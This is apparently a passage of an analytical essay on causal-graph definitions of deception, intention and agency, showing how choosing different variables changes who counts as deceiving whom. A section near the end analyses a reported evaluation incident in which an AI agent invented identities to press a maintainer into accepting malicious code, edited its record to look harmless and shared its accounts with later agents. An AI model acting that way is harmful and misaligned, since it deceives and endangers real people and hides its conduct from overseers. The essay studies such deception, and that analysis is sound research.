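In the original war game, the target can only attack or not attack. Suppose "not attacking" covers two actions. The target can stand down or stay on guard, which is safe but slightly wasteful.

| Target's action | Payoff if the signaller is strong | Payoff if the signaller is weak | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Guard | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
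| Attack | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

When the signaller always defends, the target guards. The target would stand down if it knew that the signaller was strong, and attack if it knew that the signaller was weak. Because it does neither, it does not believe that the signaller is strong or that the signaller is weak. The signaller therefore does not deceive the target, because the target has no false belief.

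A modeller who records only whether the target attacks gets the opposite result. The target does not attack, just as it would not if it knew the signaller was strong, but it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. Under this description, the target believes that the signaller is strong, so the bluff counts as deception in this graph, even though the bluff and the response are the same as in the other graph.

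The extra option matters because it raises the confidence that the target needs before it acts as though the signaller were certainly strong. The threshold is a probability of 0.5 with two options and 0.95 with three. More options can raise this threshold further. Suppose the target can send home any share q of its troops, and earns

1 − (q − s)²

where s is 1 if the signaller is strong and 0 if it is weak. At a probability of 0.9, it does best to send home 90 per cent of them. If it knew the signaller was strong, it would send home all of them. In this version, the target believes that the signaller is strong only if it is completely certain, so a bluff that leaves any doubt at all can never deceive it.

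Adding detail to the variables does not fix the problem of treating belief as all or nothing, and can make it worse. Ward and colleagues require the target's actual decision to be *the same* as the one it would make with full knowledge. If the decision variable also recorded the time of day, a target that would have gone home ten minutes earlier with full knowledge would no longer count as believing anything.

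The detailed graph does not obviously give the better answer. The bluff still works on the target, which would have attacked a signaller that retreated. It also still leaves the target worse off, with 0.95 instead of the 1 it would get facing an honest signaller. Both graphs satisfy the 2022 definition of an incentive to deceive, which does not require a belief. In the shop, a customer who buys the heater but also borrows one in case the delivery is late would not have believed the promise, so the software would not count as deceptive, just because the customer was careful.

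The coarse graph does have a detectable fault if it includes the target's payoff. It assigns not attacking a payoff of 0.95, which is what the target gets by guarding. Suppose a scout now tells the target whether the signaller is strong. The coarse graph predicts an average payoff of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955, but the actual average is 1, because the target stands down instead of guarding when the signaller is strong. An observer who records attacks but not payoffs would never notice the difference.

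### Leaving out what the deception is about

Propositions are about the variables in the graph, so if the modeller leaves out the signaller's type, there is no proposition that the signaller is strong, and nobody can state it or believe it falsely. There is still a proposition that the signaller defends, but it is true, and the target can see that. The honest policy of retreating when weak can't be defined either, because it depends on the signaller's type. The closest remaining policy is to retreat at random one time in ten, which earns 2.62 on average and gives the target no information.

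The payoffs sometimes reveal this omission. When the signaller always defends and the target never attacks, the signaller earns 3 and the target 1 if the signaller is strong, and they earn 2 and 0 if it is weak. Their payoffs rise and fall together, but a graph without the type can't explain this, because the random inputs in a causal game are independent of one another. The graph therefore implies that in 18 per cent of games one side will get its higher payoff and the other its lower one, which never actually happens.

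If the modeller also leaves out the signaller's reward for doing what suits its type, the signaller earns 2 every time and the trace disappears. The smaller graph then fits all the data it covers, even though it cannot represent the deception.

Leaving out the target's payoff has a similar effect for a different reason. In the graph, the target's decision then affects only the signaller's payoff, which the target doesn't care about. If the experimenter makes the signaller's payoff independent of what the target does, the target still adapts to changes in the share of weak signallers. The procedure for finding agents identifies an agent only if this adaptation stops, so it classifies the target's action as an ordinary variable, and the graph contains no target to deceive.

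The shop's data could easily have this gap. A shop normally records whether a customer bought the heater, but not whether the customer was warm at the weekend. A graph built from those records could represent the software as an agent that pursues sales and the customer as a process that produces those sales.

### An umpire who seems to see the ball

In an example from Ward and colleagues, an umpire makes an honest mistake by calling a ball in when it was out. Their graph can show that the mistake was honest because it contains both the ball and the umpire's imperfect view of it.

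Suppose a modeller leaves out the umpire's view and draws an arrow directly from the ball to the call. The errors then have to become part of the umpire's policy, which is to call correctly with probability 0.99 and wrongly with probability 0.01, depending on a private random input. For the ball in question, this input has the value that produces a wrong call. With the same input, the umpire would have called the ball out if it had been in. The umpire therefore did not believe that the ball was in, and even counts as believing that it was out, so the call looks like one made against the umpire's own knowledge.

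One could avoid this conclusion by letting the umpire choose a new policy after learning where the ball landed. An umpire who wants to be right would then call every ball correctly, so they would have said "in" if the ball had been in, and the mistake is innocent again. However, the umpire in this graph already sees where each ball lands, so learning this should change nothing. Nothing in the graph explains why an umpire who sees the ball and wants to be right would ever be wrong.

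For the wrong call to count as deception, the umpire must also intend the player's response, which depends on what the umpire wants. If the umpire earns 1 when the player responds correctly and 0 otherwise, the umpire does not intend the mistaken response in either graph, because guaranteeing it could not make any other policy more attractive. Suppose instead that the umpire earns 1 when the player accepts a call without arguing, and prefers accurate calls when the payoff is the same. The umpire could also stay silent, but the player would then argue over every ball. Silence would be as good as making calls only if the player's responses were guaranteed for every ball, including the one the umpire got wrong. The umpire therefore intends the mistaken response, and the call is a deception only in the graph without the umpire's view.

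Unlike the two descriptions of the guarding target, these two graphs make different predictions about what would happen if the umpire got better glasses. If the wrong calls stopped, the errors came from the umpire's view and the smaller graph is wrong. An umpire with a habit of reversing one call in a hundred would keep doing so. A modeller could make the same mistake in the shop example by leaving out the stock record. Software that repeated an incorrect record would then appear to have known when the heater would arrive and said something else.

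### Merged outcomes and convenient comparisons

Merging variables can change what an agent intends, even if the agents and the facts stay the same. When Bob burned down his garage, he intended to collect the insurance money but not to destroy Alice's car. Suppose a modeller merges the payment and the car into one variable, "consequences of the fire", which takes the value "Bob paid, car destroyed". Burning the garage is worth 6 to Bob. If that outcome were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intends the whole outcome, including the destruction of the car.

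Merging the variables need not lose any information. The new variable can have four values, one for each combination of payment and car, and the graph then gives every event the same probability as before. But the definition can guarantee only whole variables, at the values they would actually have taken, so it cannot guarantee the payment alone. A modeller could still work out from the merged graph that Bob would leave his garage alone if he were paid and the car stayed intact. This would clear him, but the definition does not take it into account.

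A modeller can also remove an intention by choosing what to compare the agent's policy with. Compared with an honest policy, the signaller that always defends intends the target to spare it when it is weak. Suppose instead that the only alternative is a strange policy of retreating when strong and defending when weak, which earns 0.2 on average because the target attacks every strong signaller. Both policies defend when the signaller is weak, with the same results. Guaranteeing an outcome in that setting therefore cannot make the alternative more attractive, so the signaller has no intentions there. Since the target's belief is false only in that setting, there is no deception.

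With this reference policy, the program by Sahbane and colleagues would approve a signaller that always defends. A modeller can achieve the same result less conspicuously by limiting the list of possible actions. If a weak signaller in the graph can only defend, every policy available for comparison defends when weak.

### What kind of disagreement each change produces

These changes have three kinds of effect. Some choices appear twice because their effect depends on what else is in the graph.

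| Effect | Changes that produce it |
|---|---|
| Somebody else becomes the deceiver | Leaving out the operator; combining or separating the payoffs of an operator and an adaptive device |
| The deception disappears | Distinguishing guarding from standing down; leaving out the signaller's type or the target's payoff; comparing the signaller only with a policy that also defends when weak |
| One graph is wrong about what happens | Leaving out the umpire's view; leaving out the signaller's type but keeping both payoffs that depend on it; leaving out the operator when she can no longer change the setting |

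If changing the variables changes only who the deceiver is, a regulator trying to protect customers may not have to resolve the disagreement. The disagreement matters more to a court assigning blame or to engineers deciding what to fix. Retraining may stop an adaptive device from bluffing, but a fixed device will bluff for as long as its operator wants it to.

A change of variables that makes the deception disappear is more worrying, because the target still suffers the loss. In the original war game, the target does 0.1 worse on average against a signaller that always defends than against an honest one, whatever policy the modeller chooses for the comparison. A company that had to show its software never deceives customers would have a reason to prefer graphs with many customer options, few facts about the product and an unusual reference policy. Bob's case is the reverse, since a prosecutor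 could make a side effect count as intentional by merging it with the aim.

Errors about what happens are easier to deal with because an experiment can expose them. In these examples, it would be enough to give the umpire better glasses, change v after the operator has retired, or compare the two sides' payoffs.

### Fake identities in a security test

The same questions apply to a real incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When the code was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier activity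 to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. The details come mainly from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American but plans an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

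A graph without the evaluators could have five variables: whether the code is harmless, what the agent does to promote it, whether the maintainer approves it, whether the agent solves its challenge, and the maintainer's interest in keeping the project safe. The agent probably wanted the approval as a means to solving the challenge. One could test this by guaranteeing the approval and seeing whether the agent still invented identities, but AISI does not report such an experiment.

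Even so, the attempt on the maintainer does not meet the conditions for deception. The maintainer acted as someone who knew the code was malicious would, and so did not believe it was harmless. Ward and colleagues' conditions have no category for attempted deception. A graph with more of the maintainer's decisions might contain a completed deception. For example, if the maintainer had answered the fake accounts as though they belonged to separate people, but would have ignored them knowing they did not, the agent could have deceived the maintainer about who was behind them.

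AISI also describes a real case of guarding, in which a member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. If a graph recorded only whether people opened the code, and this person would not have opened code they knew to be malicious, they would count as believing that it was harmless. The detailed description is clearly better here because they suspected the opposite.

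Adding the evaluators to the game does not make them the deceivers. They had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. But their payoff differs from that of the operator, who is the deceiver in the war game. The operator gains when the target holds back, whereas the evaluators wanted to measure what the models could do and gained nothing if a stranger approved malicious code. Because no path runs from the maintainer's decision to the evaluators' payoff, they cannot have intended the approval.

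The larger graph therefore has a deceiver only if the agent is a decision-maker in it. If a modeller treats the trained model as a fixed mechanism that the evaluators switched on, nobody in the graph was trying to mislead the maintainer, because the mechanism makes no decisions and the evaluators had no motive to mislead. That would be a strange description of an agent that invented identities and hid what it had done. Including the process that trained the model could put a decision-maker back in the graph, as it does for the thermostat.

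Whether the graph includes the evaluators' prompt also changes how the agent's choice looks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. If the graph leaves out the prompt, the agent seems to have preferred deceiving people to solving the challenge legitimately, whereas including the prompt suggests that the agent was looking for a way round an obstacle it thought was real. Leaving out the prompt is like leaving out the umpire's view, because in both cases the graph lacks something the decision-maker had observed. But the prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found that the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

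The modeller must also choose where one agent ends and another begins. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A graph of a single run would treat an inherited account as part of the environment. A graph of the whole evaluation might contain several agents that contributed to the same attempt or, if they adapted to a shared payoff, a single agent spread across runs.

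Finally, the agent may not have known that it was dealing with real people. Willison (2026), a technology blogger, quotes AISI's technical report as describing the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". AISI calls the evidence so far mixed and cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its actions had real effects, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent took the maintainer for part of the exercise, it resembles Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. It would have been trying to fool a simulated character in its own model, but a real person in the objective model. Researchers could test whether this difference affects the agent's behaviour by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the internet, telling some agents that the maintainers are real and others that they are simulated.

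## Rules for choosing variables and what they can settle

Kenton and colleagues give four rules for choosing variables, which one can use to reject some badly made graphs without first deciding who deceived whom. A variable should stand for something that matters, either because an agent can use it to influence events or because somebody values it for its own sake. It should be clear how to measure and set both the variable and its mechanism. The variable's values should cover every case without overlapping. Finally, variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

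Kenton and colleagues take the last rule from Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. In that paper's view, the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once somebody has made it, the world determines which equations are correct. A poor choice then leads to wrong, misleading or incomplete answers about interventions, as in these examples from the paper:

| Choice of variables | What goes wrong |
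|---|---|
| A sergeant and a major can each order soldiers to march or give no order. | The model cannot express that the soldiers obey the major if the two orders conflict. |
| One variable records whether Suzy's rock or Billy's hits a bottle. | Both rocks might hit, or neither, and the model has no value for either case. |
| One variable records whether Martha says hello, and another whether she says it loudly. | Setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" makes no sense. |
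| A variable records whether a man gives his stuck door a solid push, but any push at all sets off the alarm. | Setting the variable to "no" may or may not set off the alarm. |

Events at different times may also need separate variables. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. If a single variable represents fire in both months, the equations have no solution, because he goes only if there is no fire, but there is a fire if he goes. Using separate variables for fires in May and June solves the problem.

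### What the rules exclude

The rules exclude fewer of the previous section's altered examples than one might hope. In one example, a modeller merged Bob's insurance payment and Alice's car into one variable, and Bob then counted as intending to destroy the car. If that variable had only the values "Bob paid, car destroyed" and "neither", it would break the rule about covering every case, because the insurer might refuse to pay. If it has four values, one for each combination, it satisfies all the rules, but Bob still counts as intending to destroy the car.

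The rules count against the coarser of the two graphs of the target that stays on guard. In that graph, "not attacking" covers both guarding and standing down, which have different payoffs, so it is unclear what setting the variable to that value would do. The stuck door example has the same fault. But rejecting the coarser graph leaves only the one where the target has no false belief and the bluff is not deception, which is the less satisfying verdict.

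The rule that variables should matter is the main guide to whether a model should include the operator behind the signaller, or the signaller's strength. What matters depends on what the modeller wants to know. Halpern and Hitchcock are more specific about disputes over causes. If two people disagree about whose shot killed a man, the model needs a variable that differs between their accounts, such as the side the bullet entered from. By the same reasoning, a dispute about whether an umpire made an honest mistake requires a variable for what the umpire saw. None of the rules covers the choice of reference policies, because these are not variables.

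### Whether new variables can keep changing the verdict

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that if adding variables to a model stopped changing a causal verdict after some point, this would be a strong reason to accept the model reached by then. If the verdict kept alternating as variables were added, a lawyer could reasonably object to any of the models.

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that the verdict on whether one event caused another can alternate forever as variables are added, even if every new variable preserves all relations between the old ones. In one of his examples of this pattern, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, nobody puts in any poison, and the man survives. The question is whether the antidote caused his survival.

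| Variables in the model | When the man survives | Is the antidote a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote, survival | Always | No |
| The same, and whether an assassin adds poison | If there is no poison or there is an antidote | Yes |
| The same, and whether the antidote neutralises that poison | If there is no poison or the antidote neutralises it | No |
| The same, and whether a second assassin adds poison | If the first poison is absent or neutralised, and the second is absent or there is an antidote | Yes |

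In the second row, Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us imagine that the assassin did add poison. The man would then have survived only with the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause. The definition also requires that the antidote would still have saved him if other variables between the antidote and his survival had kept their actual values. In the third row, one of these variables is whether the antidote neutralises any poison. It actually neutralised none, and if we hold this fixed while imagining the poison, he dies despite the antidote, so it is not a cause. The second assassin's poison has no such variable yet, so the antidote becomes a cause again.

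Halpern's remedy is to consider only imagined cases that are at least as normal as what actually happened. People do not normally poison coffee, so the antidote is not a cause in any row. He proves that adding variables can never turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, provided it would be abnormal for the new variables to take values other than those their equations give them in the actual case. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more cannot turn it back.

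Halpern calls this condition strong but thinks it is often reasonable in practice, because the variables nobody mentions usually have their expected values. This argument doesn't suit deception well, because someone who wants to deceive has a reason to hide unusual facts. In the war game, for example, the bluff deceives the target only when the signaller is unexpectedly weak.

Appeals to normality give the modeller another choice. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that one could make any causal claim false by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative. To guide the ranking, they look to statistics, morality, institutional rules and proper functioning. In one experiment they describe, a university department let administrative assistants take pens but forbade professors to do so. People were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's,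 although the situations were otherwise similar. In the definition of deception, an honest reference policy similarly sets the standard against which we compare what the signaller did.

### Intentions are more stable than causes

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention is less vulnerable to alternation. Suppose a new variable preserves all relations between the old ones and has no random input of its own, and the agent does not observe it. Guaranteeing any of the old outcomes then affects the agent's payoff exactly as it did before. A smallest set of old outcomes that explained the agent's choice still explains it, so the new variable cannot remove an intention as long as the reference policies stay the same. Ward and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their definition.

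Adding a variable to the model can still make another outcome count as intended. The student who studies for good grades and a job counts as intending to get the job only once the model includes her sense of accomplishment. But once an outcome counts as intended, further additions of this kind cannot change that.

The same reasoning applies to deception. If no agent observes the new variable, each would decide as before, so their beliefs about the old variables stay the same. Adding the variable may reveal a deception but cannot remove one. Other changes can remove one, such as splitting one of the target's options in two, turning a decision into an ordinary variable, or adding a variable that an agent observes, like the umpire's view of the ball.

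### When a simpler model is a faithful summary

One can also ask when it is safe to leave detail out. Suppose two heaters with power A and B warm a room to a temperature of

10 + 2(A + B)

A simpler model replaces A and B with the total power T, and gives the temperature as 10 + 2T. If T is 3, the room is at 16 degrees however the power is divided between the heaters. But if the second heater stands by an open window and warms the room only half as much, the temperature is 10 + 2A + B. Setting T to 3 could then produce any temperature from 13 to 16 degrees, so no equation in T alone is correct.

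A simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome always gives the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simpler model. Jørgensen and colleagues use a test of this kind for collective agents. It gives a more exact meaning to the rule that it should be clear how to set a variable, since every way of setting T must have the same effect on everything else in the simpler model.

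A simpler model can pass this test and still lead to different labels for the same events. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle, the bottle breaks if either of them throws. The throws have identical roles, so both are causes under Halpern and Hitchcock's definition. If the model also includes whose rock hits the intact bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. The bottle's fate is the same in both models for every combination of throws.

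The label "believes" can change in the same way. The signaller gets the same payoff whether the target guards or stands down, so merging these two actions changes no prediction in a graph that records only that payoff and whether the target attacks. But the merged graph no longer distinguishes what the target does from what it would do if it knew the signaller was strong, so the target now counts as having a belief it did not have before.

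The labels "decision" and "agent" can also change with the model's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues regard both the two-agent graph of the actor and critic and the simpler one-agent graph as accurate. All these labels depend on comparisons, for example between two decisions or between a set of outcomes and its smaller subsets, and a simpler model has fewer things to compare. A simplified model meant to preserve beliefs would therefore have to keep separate any decisions that must be distinguished under the definition of belief. Kenton and colleagues consider the level of detail particularly important and warn that it may affect whether one finds any agents, but they offer no rule for choosing it.

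### When behaviour looks irrational

When behaviour makes no sense in a graph, the graph is often missing a variable. The mouse on ice seemed to pick its square badly when the graph left out its choice, and the umpire seemed to miscall a clearly visible ball when the graph left out the umpire's imperfect view.

The mistake may also be assuming that the agent's model contains everything in the observer's model. For example, GPT-4 first translated dangerous instructions and then refused, which makes sense if it did not at first recognise what the instructions were for.

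This sign is useful only if the modeller tests the suspected variable, for instance by giving the umpire better glasses. Some agents do make mistakes, as the language models did when they measured too few blocks while building towers. A modeller who explains every odd action with a secret payoff can make any behaviour look rational but cannot predict what the agent will do next.

### Using the agent's own picture of the world

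Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests using the agent's own model of the situation to choose between the remaining frames. This works well for questions about intention. If Bob thinks of the insurance payment and Alice's car as separate, a prosecutor should not merge them. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, who was in fact his uncle, because he thought of them as two people. The right variables then depend on how the agent models the situation, so the modeller can be wrong about them.

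The main difficulty is finding out which variables the agent itself uses. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that assessing intentions from behaviour requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's. Richens and Everitt's method can recover parts of an agent's model by changing its environment, but the experimenter chooses which variables to change. The results can show how the agent takes these variables to be connected, but not whether it would itself have divided the situation into those variables.

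This approach also works less well for agency and deception than for intention. We can ask how an agent sees the world only after deciding that it is an agent and what counts as part of it. The operator and the device in the war game could have different models, and a company made up of a manager and some software might have no single model. Deception also involves a target with its own model and a proposition that must be false in the actual world. Even perfect knowledge of the signaller's model would not be enough to decide whether to distinguish guarding from standing down.

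### Choosing the frame for a purpose

Another option is to choose variables according to the purpose of the inquiry. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a serious road accident that a traffic engineer blames on the design of the road, an educator on the driver's poor training, a sociologist on the pub nearby, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all these answers reasonable. Each corresponds to a different choice of variables, so the experts can name different causes without any of them being wrong about the equations.

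The shop's engineers would similarly want a graph with the prompt, the stock record and the training process, because they can change these. A court considering the manager's guilt would need the instruction and what the manager knew about the software. Someone predicting next month's complaints might only need to know how often the software makes false promises, not whether anybody intended them.

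This approach has trouble when people with opposing purposes have to accept the same verdict. A company may want a graph that clears its software, and a customer one that condemns it. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes for an accident must be able to justify the model, and that the opposing lawyer must know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Their guidelines help, but they do not expect the guidelines to leave only one acceptable model.

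An institution could settle some of the remaining choices in advance. Halpern and Hitchcock note that legal standards for seat belt strength help determine when a broken belt counts as the cause of a death. If a belt met the standard but broke under extreme force, the circumstances of the crash would count as the cause under the law. A regulator could likewise require any graph of a sales system to include the stock record and the customer's payoff, and require a comparison with an honest policy. This would prevent several of the manoeuvres that made deception disappear in the war game. However, the verdict would then depend partly on the regulator's idea of what a seller owes its customers, which the regulator would have to defend on other grounds.

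### Keeping only the verdicts that every frame supports

A more cautious approach is to report only what holds in every reasonable frame, so that nobody can say the modeller picked the frame to get the result. Some useful claims meet this standard. In both the one-agent and two-agent graphs of the actor and critic, the program will change its action if the rewards change and it has time to learn. In the war game, the bluff leaves the target worse off than honesty would, whether or not the graph distinguishes guarding from standing down.

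But a verdict fails if a single frame contradicts it, so the result depends on which frames count as reasonable. If a company could add a graph where customers have many more options, it might clear itself of deception without changing its software. A criminal court may accept a standard that favours the accused like this, but a regulator responsible for preventing harm probably should not. Halpern's alternating verdicts also show that the next model may give a different verdict even when all the models built so far give the same one.

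The verdicts common to all the graphs may also be too general to act on. If the only verdict common to the graphs of the shop is that somebody on the seller's side deceived the customer, that might justify a refund, but the company still wouldn't know whether to retrain the software or discipline the manager.
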